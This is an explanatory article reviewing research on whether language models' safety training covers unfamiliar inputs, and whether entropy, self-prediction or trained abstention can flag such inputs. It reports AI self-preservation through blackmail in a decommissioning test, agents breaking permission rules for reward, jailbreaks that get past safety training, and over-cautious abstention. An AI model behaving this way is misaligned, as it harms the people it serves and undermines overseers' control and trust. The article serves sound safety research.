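# Can an aligned AI model know when its safety training does not cover an input?

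## What does it mean for an input to fall outside a model's safety training?

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece. It can also act by writing commands for other software to run. Safety training is the part of its training meant to make it refuse, comply or take care in the right cases. Developers train the model on a finite set of situations, but users bring it others, and its good behaviour is not guaranteed to extend to those situations.

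If the model, or a program monitoring it, could recognise inputs where the good behaviour is missing, the model could limit the damage by abstaining (giving no substantive answer or taking no action) or escalating (passing the input to a stronger model, a slower check or a person). Either response needs an uncertainty signal, which is a number computed from the model or the input that is high when nobody should trust the model's behaviour on that input. Researchers have many candidate signals, but judging them requires knowing what they should detect, and "an input outside the safety training" is less clear than it sounds.

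### How a model gets its safety training

Pretraining comes first. The developer takes a vast body of text (web pages, books, code) and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a text of tokens x₁, …, x_T, training minimises

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

A model that has only been pretrained can continue almost any text, but that is all it does. After a request, it might produce an answer, three more requests, or a fictional scene in which a villain answers.

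The developer then collects supervised examples, which are inputs paired with good responses, and trains the model on the responses with the same formula. Some of these are safety examples, such as a request for a stranger's home address paired with a polite refusal, or a question about medicine doses paired with a careful answer. From this point it helps to see the model as a policy, written π(y | x), a rule that assigns a probability to every response or action y given an input x.

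Writing ideal responses is slow, and comparing two responses is quicker. So human or AI judges look at two responses to the same input and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model r(x, y), to score responses in line with those picks. The usual formula is

P(judge prefers yₐ to y_b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, yₐ) − r(x, y_b)))).

Equal scores predict even odds, and a lead of 2 predicts that the judge picks the leader about 88% of the time.

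Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The policy writes responses to a stock of training inputs, the reward model scores them (or a program does, where it can check the result directly), and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀, so that the quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

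where KL measures how far apart two policies are and β sets the weight of the penalty. The average E runs over the training inputs. No term in the formula refers to any other input, and what the policy does elsewhere is whatever the adjusted parameters happen to produce.

Safety data are far narrower than pretraining data, mostly because they take more work to produce. Web text already exists and contains the tokens the model learns to predict, but a safety example needs a situation that somebody thought of and a judgement about the right response. Pretraining corpora run to trillions of tokens. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe their work on the safety training of Claude, Anthropic's model family. The larger of the example sets they built against one family of failures held about 85 million tokens, though it was only one part of the safety training.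 They also acknowledge that nobody can list every scenario in which the model might misbehave. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call the resulting failure "mismatched generalization", in which the model's abilities extend to a domain that its safety training does not cover.

### Covered inputs

It is tempting to define the inside of the safety training by resemblance, so that an input is inside if it looks like the examples. A definition by behaviour is more useful. Call an input covered when safety training reliably produces the intended behaviour on it. If G(x) is the set of responses to x that the developers would accept on reflection, then x is covered, at tolerance δ, when

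π(G(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is needed because a model samples its responses, so the same request can get a good response one time and a bad one another. How small δ should be depends on the stakes. It should be smaller when a bad response could lose a company's records than when it would be a clumsy refusal to share a recipe.

G(x) stands for the whole intended behaviour, which usually includes doing the task, so a low rate of safety violations is not evidence of coverage when the model is failing at the task. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) trained the language model Mistral-7B to write plans under safety constraints in Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, and tested it on new problems from the same puzzle. The model broke the constraints in 10% of cases after supervised examples and in 4% after reinforcement learning, compared with 2% before any of this training. But most of the plans it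 wrote before training failed, through bad formatting or impossible moves, before they got far enough to break a safety constraint.

Familiarity and coverage can come apart in both directions, as some invented household cases show:

| | The model behaves well (covered) | The model behaves badly (not covered) |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar**: close to the safety examples | Someone asks how to store bleach in a house with a toddler. The model gives the usual sensible advice. | Someone asks how to kill a frozen Python process. The model refuses, apparently over the word "kill". |
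| **Unfamiliar**: unlike the safety examples | Someone asks in a mixture of Welsh and emoji whether yesterday's rice is safe to eat. The model gives the careful answer it would give in English. | A model with access to a family calendar has to fix a clash. It deletes a grandmother's dentist appointment and asks nobody. |

A detector that measures only how much an input differs from the training data (how far out-of-distribution, or OOD, it is) would flag the rice and let the Python question through. Unfamiliarity may still be a decent clue, since the calendar case is surely more common than the table makes it look, but how good a clue it is needs to be measured.

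An input can be familiar to a model from pretraining but unlike its safety examples. Calendars are common in pretraining data, but if the safety examples contain only conversation, safety training doesn't cover a calendar task. A signal that reflects all of the model's training could easily make the task look covered anyway.

### Three doubts that look alike

People who call a model "unsure" may mean quite different things. The doubt may be about whether the answer is true. A question about the date of a skirmish in a fourteenth-century border war is routine and harmless to answer, but the model may get the date wrong. The doubt may instead be about whether answering is right, as when a caller asks a landlord's assistant for a former tenant's new address. The assistant has the address on file and gets such requests every week, but it may be wrong to share it. The doubt may also be about whether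 the input is of a known kind. If someone asks for the capital of Australia through a crossword clue in Esperanto, "Canberra" is true and harmless, but the model may not have seen that kind of question before.

A signal that detects one of these doubts well can be useless for another. In the landlord case, a perfect signal for doubt about truth would be near zero, because the address is correct. For safety, the most important doubt is whether answering or acting is right, and the other two matter as far as they help with it. Doubt about truth helps when a model is asked about a medicine dose, for example, because a false answer would be unsafe.

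Doubt also differs in where it comes from. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty from lack of training data, which more data would reduce. What remains however much data arrives goes by the name of aleatoric uncertainty: a fair coin is as unpredictable after a million tosses as before the first. One standard way to separate them is to imagine many models that all fit the training data, and to compare their averaged prediction with their separate ones. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is,

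epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

Suppose two such models each assign probabilities to answering and refusing. If both put 50% on each option, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each model's own prediction, so the epistemic part is zero. Both models have learned that the two options are equally likely, perhaps because the judges split on the case. If instead one model puts 99% on answering and the other puts 99% on refusing, the average is still 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits. The difference of 0.92 bits is epistemic, because the training data didn't determine the answer and the two models generalized differently. A few more relevant examples would resolve the disagreement.

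"Coverage" also has technical meanings in two neighbouring fields. In selective prediction, where a system may decline to answer, it means the share of inputs the system answers. In conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that guarantee success with a probability the user chooses, it means that probability. A system could answer 70% of its inputs with a 95% guarantee and still meet inputs that its safety training does not cover. From here on, "coverage" has only the safety sense, "answer rate" means the share of inputs answered, and "guarantee level" means the guaranteed probability.

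### How far safety training carries

Some released models have gaps in their safety training. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent with access to a firm's email learns that it is due to be decommissioned and that the man in charge of this is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues later considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety data might not have covered this kind of situation. They attributed it mostly to the lack of coverage. Nearly all the data for training harmless behaviour were chats with a user, while the test had the model working on its own with tools.

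They think that when safety training doesn't cover an input, the model reverts to its pretraining habits, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as stories about AI tend to continue. Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It also misbehaved a good deal under its own name, so whatever safety training had attached to the name "Claude" only partly governed its behavior.

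That may have been an accident of one company's data, but in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) suspect that safe behaviour is generally harder to carry over to new tasks than skill is. To test this, they trained one agent to imitate a teacher that does its tasks safely and another to imitate a teacher that just does the tasks. They then measured how closely each agent matched its own teacher on tasks from training and on new ones.

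In one experiment, a small neural network flies a simulated quadcopter to a target position. The network receives the craft's position, tilt and velocities and sets the thrust of its four rotors. The unsafe teacher heads for the target. One safe teacher also stays out of a fixed set of forbidden cubes (risk avoidance), and another tries to perform as well as possible under the worst push from a force of limited strength (risk handling). In the other experiment, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model from Meta, operates customer-records software through a text-only browser for tasks such as "create an account with this name and this email". The teacher is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with or without safety requirements in its instructions, such as telling the user before saving personal information or warning about an invalid email address before continuing.

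Mean imitation errors, where lower means closer to the teacher:

| Agent | Teacher | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (risk avoidance) | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (risk handling) | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |

On the training tasks, the agents perform about equally well (the quadcopter differences are within the spread of the repeated trials). On new targets, the safe quadcopters' errors are about six and eight times the unsafe one's. The customer-records agent with the unsafe teacher barely gets worse on new tasks, while with the safe teacher its error rises by more than half. These errors measure how far an agent departs from its teacher, not how often it causes accidents, and an agent might well depart from a cautious teacher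 without harming anyone. Still, the pattern is worrying because performance on the training tasks does not reveal the problem.

Slutzky and colleagues also have a theorem, for about the simplest system in which the question makes sense. The state x moves according to

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ,

where u is the agent's action and w a disturbance. The reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, and the matrix Q specifies the task. For every Q, control theory supplies a best controller K(Q), a matrix that turns states into actions. There is one version, K_unsafe, for disturbances that are mere random noise, and another, K_safe, which does as well as possible against the worst disturbances of limited total size. So K is a map from tasks to behaviour, and one can ask how steep the map is. The Lipschitz constant gives the answer as the largest ratio of change in behaviour to change in task:

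Lip(K) = sup ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖.

When this is large, two nearly identical tasks can call for very different behaviour, and a training example is a poor guide to its neighbours. Under some technical conditions on the matrices,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) · Lip(K_unsafe),

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well A, B and R line up. With the rest fixed, the factor in front grows without limit as ‖A‖ shrinks.

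For a picture of steepness, think of a target that moves a metre to the left. The direct route to it hardly changes, but the route that avoids an obstacle may flip to the obstacle's other side. (This is only a picture. The theorem deals with disturbances and has no obstacles in it.)

The factor can also be smaller than one, in which case the inequality does not determine which map is steeper. In simulations, the safe map was consistently steeper, even where the technical conditions did not hold. When the agent matched its teacher perfectly on every training task, its error on new tasks averaged 1,266 with the safe teacher and 14 with the unsafe one. More practice on the training tasks could not have helped, because the agent's error on them was already zero.

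It is hard to say how much of this applies to large language models. The theorem concerns linear systems and uses steepness as a proxy for how hard it is to generalise. The experiments involve only imitation, and their language model is tiny by the standards of 2026. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more safety training on a subset of tasks may not be enough. Their results most directly support the claim that safety carries over less well than skill does, but safety could still carry over fairly well.

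Kutasov and colleagues first tried to fix the blackmail problem by training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the test. Each scenario gave the model an unethical way to reach its goal, and they kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take it. This training lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When they trained on new responses in which the model also reasoned openly about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

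The researchers then tried training examples much less like the test. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model, which has no tools and nothing at stake, gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why). Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader automated audit. Most of the effect seems to come from the quality of the reasoning, since misbehaviour went back up to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution.

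How closely the training data resembled the test was a poor guide to how well a model would behave on it. Training on near-copies of the test also made the score misleading, because a model could do well on the test and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such near-copies. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those examples.

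Other distant material helped too. Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training gave a small improvement, even though the conversations never called for those tools. In a related Anthropic project, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), teaching models the content of the document that specifies their behaviour improved how they generalised from later alignment training. Opus 4.5 scored zero on these dilemmas, but the set of tests is finite, and Kutasov and colleagues do not rule out scenarios where it would still act harmfully.

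Transfer also occurs when training uses rewards and penalties. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built office-like tasks in which breaking a stated rule earns more reward than any honest strategy. For example, an agent could gain by making more calls to an outside service than it has permission for. Shen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, either on task reward alone or on task reward minus a fixed penalty for any violation along the way. The training tasks were about permission to use resources. In the test tasks, an agent prepares a release, but the owner changes the validation rule after the check has passed, so the old evidence no longer counts. Both versions of the model did all the actual work on 32 such tasks, but the one trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the one trained without it.

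This comparison somewhat overstates how much caution the penalty taught. Training on task reward alone can make a model worse than it was at the start, and on one of the resource tasks it cut safe completion from 72.9% to 25.0%, so part of the gap between the two models may be harm that the penalty prevented. Transfer was also less consistent elsewhere. When the approval itself created new obligations, safe completion rose from 27.1% to 62.5%. When training covered only reporting tasks and the test was about resources, profitable violations fell from 45.2% to 27.4%. These are real gains, and Shen got them on tasks whose instructions spelled out the rules. But an agent that breaks the rules in a quarter of its attempts is not reliable enough to meet the definition of a covered input. Average behaviour can improve a lot on a new kind of task while most individual inputs stay uncovered.

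In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for and in audits of multi-turn conversations. Tests already existed for all ten failures.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less optimistic. It said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier successes, because Kutasov and colleagues searched many datasets to find the few that generalized, and could identify them only with a held-out test. The training data alone do not show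 whether an untested input is covered.

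## Does a model's own uncertainty reveal such inputs?

If the training data cannot show whether safety training covers an input, the trained model's uncertainty might. Anyone with access to the model's next-token probabilities can measure this uncertainty with almost no extra computation. The measurement would be useful if the model were more uncertain on inputs for which safety training had not taught it a definite response.

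### Signals from the policy

The most common signal is token entropy, the spread of the next-token probabilities. For an input x and the tokens y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ so far, the entropy at position t is

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · log₂ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. Averaging Hₜ over a response gives one number for the response. A simpler signal is the gap between the two most probable tokens, which is small when the choice was close. Another is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y | x), which is large when the response as a whole was improbable.

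All of these react to wording. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer, but a model that hesitates between them has some token entropy. Semantic entropy gets around this by sampling several responses, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the entropy over the groups c:

SE = −Σ_c p(c | x) · log₂ p(c | x).

Another measure of uncertainty is stated confidence, the number a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. A final measure is the probability of refusing, which anyone can estimate by sending the same request many times and counting the refusals.

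Take the landlord's assistant again, with invented numbers. The first token of its reply begins either the former tenant's address (97%) or an apology (3%), so the entropy there is

−0.97 · log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 · log₂ 0.03 ≈ 0.19 bits.

After that, the model copies the street and number with almost no uncertainty. The probability that five samples all contain the address is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, and in that case the estimated semantic entropy is zero. If the same model is asked for something to put on toast, it might answer butter, jam, honey or cheese with a probability of 25% each.

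| Signal | Former tenant's address | Something to put on toast |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the deciding token | 0.19 bits | 2 bits |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 94 points | 0 points |
| Semantic entropy | 0.19 bits | 2 bits |
| Stated confidence that the answer is correct | 99% | 99% |
| Probability of refusing | 3% | 0% |

A threshold on entropy would send the toast to a human reviewer and release the address. The model's stated confidence doesn't help either, because it concerns only whether the answer is true. The 3% chance of refusing is weak evidence of a problem, but only for someone who already suspects that the model should refuse.

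Each of these signals describes only the policy π. But whether an input is covered depends on how π relates to G(x), the set of responses the developers would accept, and G(x) appears in none of the formulas. The signals can still indicate coverage indirectly if safety training makes a model certain on inputs where it succeeds and leaves it uncertain where it fails. Only experiments can show whether safety training has this effect.

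### Entropy and unsafe answers

An early test seemed to find the link. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, put malicious prompts from two collections, AttaQ and AutoDAN, to three versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2. They then checked whether the unsafe responses were also the uncertain ones. Their yardstick was AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe response has a higher uncertainty than a random safe one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With negative log-likelihood as the signal, they found:

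| Version of Llama 2 | AttaQ: safe responses | AttaQ: AUROC | AutoDAN: safe responses | AutoDAN: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7.4% | 0.43 | 9.0% | 0.54 |
| Supervised examples (Vicuna) | 54.1% | 0.44 | 11.5% | 0.68 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 92.1% | 0.78 | 92.5% | 0.99 |

For the last version, withholding the most uncertain 10% of responses raised the share of safe responses from 92.1% to 95.1% on AttaQ and from 92.5% to 99.4% on AutoDAN. Counting hedge words such as "perhaps" did not help here (0.51 and 0.41), although it had been the best signal for unanswerable questions.

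The table is less encouraging for the present question than the last row suggests. Uncertainty picked out the unsafe responses of a model that was already safe more than nine times out of ten. Vicuna gave in to nearly nine in ten AutoDAN prompts, and there the entropy signals were at chance or below it. So the signal caught stray failures in territory that the safety training had largely mastered, and it did poorly where the training had mostly failed, which is where one would need it. (The three versions differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

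Another possible explanation for the good results is that refusals are formulaic. Stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" have low entropy because their words are easy to predict. *Safety Instincts* (2025) compared refusals with harmful outputs in four safety-trained models over 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The refusals had consistently lower entropy, by 0.365 to 0.684 on average. In their main results, Tomani and colleagues sorted responses by keywords, in effect looking for refusal phrases, so their signal may partly have measured how formulaic the wording was. Their prompts were also all malicious, so their false-alarm figures do not show how often the signal would flag an ordinary request.

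More recent attempts to catch jailbreaks this way have had mixed results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four research projects run by AI agents, includes one that tested semantic entropy. It reasoned that a jailbreak makes safety training conflict with instruction-following, so repeated responses should contradict one another. The method did not detect jailbreaks effectively. One likely reason is that a jailbreak that works reliably produces the same harmful answer every time, as in the landlord's case. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found that the average entropy over a prompt was a weak sign of a jailbreak in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The change in entropy from token to token was a better sign, but it was strongest in the middle layers and faded at the last layer, whose output is the easiest to read.

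Entropy does not explain abstention very well, either. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three models questions about pictures, first with a plain instruction and then with an instruction to be "safe and cautious" and to answer only from clearly visible evidence. On one set of 2,000 questions, the cautious wording raised the abstention rate from 0% to 32% for Qwen3-VL, from 0% to 13% for LLaVA, and from 7% to 44% for Phi-3-Vision. At every layer, entropy and top-two gaps looked much the same for the questions each model still answered and those it now declined.

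A pattern in the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, did control the abstentions. Gupta and Chakraborty took the average activation on declined questions minus the average on answered ones, and subtracted this difference while the model was running. Qwen3-VL's abstention rate on those questions fell from 32% to 9%, and its share of correct answers rose from 63% to 81%, so it could have answered most of what it declined. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, abstentions fell from 56% to 1%, but correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, so the added answers were right about as often as random guesses. The model may have had good reason to abstain there, or the intervention may have damaged its judgement. "Safety" in this study means a cautious prompt about harmless pictures, so the results bear more on why models abstain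 than on whether they abstain from harm.

### Do different abstentions share a mechanism?

Researchers have studied models' uncertainty about facts far more than their uncertainty about harm. If a model used the same internal mechanisms for both, a signal developed for factual uncertainty might also work for uncertainty about harm.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for such machinery in Qwen3-4B, a small model. They studied three reasons to abstain (ambiguity, ignorance and safety) and built 64 pairs of questions for each, where the two questions in a pair differ only in the part that matters. One pair asks when *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that tells the two films apart. Another asks who wrote a novel, real in one version and invented in the other. A third asks for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock or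 on planning a week's meals. For each reason they computed

r = average activation when the model should abstain − average activation when it should answer,

and scaled r to length 1. Adding such a direction to the activations made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less.

The three directions are mostly distinct but overlap a little. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.19 for ignorance and safety, 0.16 for ambiguity and ignorance, and 0.09 for ambiguity and safety. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the overlap is probably not due to chance.

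The overlap is small, but it has effects. Subtracting the safety direction also made the model less likely to admit ignorance. When asked who plays an invented character in a film, the unaltered model did not recall the character, while the altered one named an actress who does not exist. Reducing a model's refusals might therefore also make it fabricate more. The ignorance and safety directions each affected both of the other behaviors, whereas the ambiguity direction changed how the model handled ignorance but not its safety refusals.

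Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), however, found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that knowledge-based and safety-based refusals share a dominant direction and separate only in the final layers. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Aaliyan that found no shared dominant direction. The results may depend largely on how researchers build the pairs, since Itai and colleagues got clearly weaker effects when they took the two halves from unrelated datasets.

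Son and colleagues found that what they learned from safety refusals carried over to refusals from ignorance more readily than the reverse. This is the most discouraging result for anyone hoping to reuse signals of factual doubt. Itai and colleagues tested two small models on questions built the same way as those used to find the directions, so their results don't show whether the directions hold up on unfamiliar inputs.

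### Can models predict their own refusals?

A model might have information about its own behaviour that no single token's probability shows. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful, along with paraphrases. Each model predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Then it received the same request in a fresh conversation. The accuracy of the predictions, in per cent, was:

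| Model | All requests | Requests it refuses 20–40% of the time | Requests it refuses 60–80% of the time | Predictions at top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 98.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 76.3 |

The first column overstates how well the models know their own behavior, because most of the requests were easy to predict. The models refused only 0.3% of borderline requests (level 3) and 57% of likely harmful ones (level 4). If they also refused every clearly harmful request and no clearly safe one, a rule that predicts refusal for the top two levels and compliance for the rest would be right about 93% of the time without any self-knowledge. The middle columns are the better test, and the models' predictions there are much less reliable.

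For some models, confidence helped identify which predictions were correct. Sonnet 4.5 gave its top confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct, so a developer could reasonably send the remaining 15% to a person. But Llama's most confident predictions were less accurate than its average prediction, and GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at top confidence.

In 60 of its 63 wrong predictions, Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal and then complied. Such requests seem worth reviewing, although Gondil did not judge whether complying with them was wrong.

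That limits what the experiment can show about coverage. The landlord's assistant hands over the address 97% of the time, and a model with perfect insight into itself would predict that rate. Self-prediction can identify inputs on which behaviour is unstable, but it does not identify those on which behaviour is consistently bad.

### Training a model to abstain

Even when a model has usable doubts, it may not act on them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some questions rest on a false premise, and others leave out something essential, such as a dog's weight in a question about what dose to give it. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones, and training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. The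 decline appeared even on mathematics problems from which the researchers had deleted the necessary facts. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts, and they gave firm final answers after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

The usual reward for reasoning tasks makes this unsurprising. It gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of success beats "I don't know". One remedy is to charge a penalty λ for a wrong answer and give 0 for abstaining. If an answer is right with probability p, then answering earns on average

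p − λ(1 − p),

which is more than 0 exactly when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 4 above 80%, and a penalty of 100 above 99%. Another version gives 1 for a right answer, a middle value c for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The expected reward for answering is then p, the probability of being right, and the reward for abstaining is c, so the threshold is c. The two schemes are equivalent, because adding the penalty λ to every reward in the first and dividing by 1 + λ gives the second, with c = λ/(1 + λ).

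Telling a model that wrong answers are penalized is not enough to make it abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, stated penalties of up to 100 in the prompts of 11 frontier models. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still answered wrongly more than 10% of the time. The researchers then added the penalty to the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a small model on puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, it answered wrongly about 15% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it answered wrongly less than 2% of the time and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether.

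On harder mathematics problems, a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and cost only about one percentage point of right ones. A penalty of 10 brought wrong answers down to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems. (Whether that is a price worth paying depends on what happens after a model abstains.)

The middle-value reward turned out to be hard to train with. In a maze where an agent could either look for the goal or walk to a nearby safe square, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that standard algorithms soon learned to walk to the safe square every time, for every c they tried from 0.3 upwards. Once a policy does one thing nearly always, it hardly ever samples the alternatives, and the learning signal that could pull it back shrinks towards zero. Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity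 for each task:

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error)).

The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, which gives the model an incentive to keep trying. It also changes the threshold rule slightly. Suppose the model chooses how often to attempt a problem, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the model should always attempt the problem when p ≥ c, as before. When p < c, it should attempt the problem a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. With c = 0.8 and a 10% chance of success, it should make an attempt in about 22% of cases, whereas under the original reward it should make none.

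The method reduced errors on both math problems and Minesweeper. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting of a 4-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 8.9%, compared with 79.1% for the setting that always tries, and its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. Arora and colleagues also tested the method on Minesweeper, where a wrong move cannot be undone. Errors fell from 17.0% to 6.0%, and wins rose from 67.4% to 77.4%, perhaps because careful play leads to positions that are easier to finish.

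One method of training models to abstain made them no better at choosing which questions to decline than a simple uncertainty threshold applied to the original models. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method, which rewards right answers with +1, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1, against a threshold on semantic entropy set to give the same answer rate. The original models would have got 84.3% of the questions declined by the trained models wrong, compared with 84.6% of those declined by the threshold. The trained models did make fewer errors overall, but mainly because training had also improved their answers.

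### Does learned abstention follow a threshold?

A model that has learned to abstain at one threshold will abstain too often for some uses and too rarely for others. Stating the threshold in the prompt would help. Kalai and colleagues proposed writing the middle-value reward into the prompt with its threshold t.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether open models follow the rule, using 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters from four model families. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of short factual questions. Adding an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. A higher threshold should increase abstention, but when t was raised from 0.5 to 0.9 with that instruction in place, the rate fell by 0.8 points. The rate had little room to rise above 91%, but even without the instruction, when it had plenty of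 room, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

The models may have had no good estimate of their chance of being right, so Moon stated the probability in the prompt. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule. Frontier models may do better, since Moon reports that the four Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as t rose. But all four would have scored higher by never answering when t was 0.75 or 0.9.

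A high abstention rate may therefore be a reaction to wording. This possibility weakens abstention as evidence that a model recognises its limits, because the model could stop abstaining when the wording changes.

### The regress

A more basic problem with trained abstention is that a model learns it from a finite set of examples, just as it learns safe behaviour, so abstention can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Training the model to recognise when its abstention is unreliable would have the same problem, because that training would also rely on a finite set of examples.

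How serious this is depends on whether safety training and abstention training fail on the same inputs. Suppose safety training fails on 10% of some new kind of input, and the abstention rule misses 10% of the inputs it should catch. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1% of the inputs, but if they coincide, both could fail on the full 10%, and the abstention training would add no protection. Abstention may still generalise more easily than knowing the right thing to do in each situation, because "stop and ask" is a suitable response in many of them.

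Moon reports the clearest failure. He trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,276 trivia questions to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 1% of a new set of questions. When he added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered 93–94%. That sentence has no bearing on whether an answer is likely to be right, but it almost completely undid the training. A second version, trained on four thresholds instead of two, followed the threshold better but failed in the same way. Moon also found that the first version chose which questions to answer no better than a rule based on how often other models get them right. It had apparently learned which questions are hard in general, but little about its own abilities.

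Moving the decision outside the model did not solve the problem. Moon fitted a threshold to the model's own estimate that its answer was true, using one set of trivia questions, and applied it to another set. At t = 0.75 it did worse than never answering. (Statistical methods can attach guarantees to such thresholds, but those rest on assumptions about where the new questions come from.)

On the other hand, Arora and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics and then tested it on AbstentionBench, which includes questions on history, medicine, geography and morals. At the most cautious setting, it had an F1 score of 0.677, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size. F1 combines catching the unanswerable questions with not declining the others. This result is an achievement because the reasoning-trained models in the original AbstentionBench study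 had got worse at abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues likewise report that their trade-off between errors and abstentions carried over from one set of medical questions to another.

Arora and colleagues claim only "hints of generalization", which seems about right. The prompt in their cautious setting includes the words "avoid guessing", and Moon's results show how much wording alone can matter. With a bolder instruction, the same trained model scored 0.472, well below the ordinary one. The generalization to new subjects therefore came from some mixture of training and prompting, but how much each contributed is unclear.

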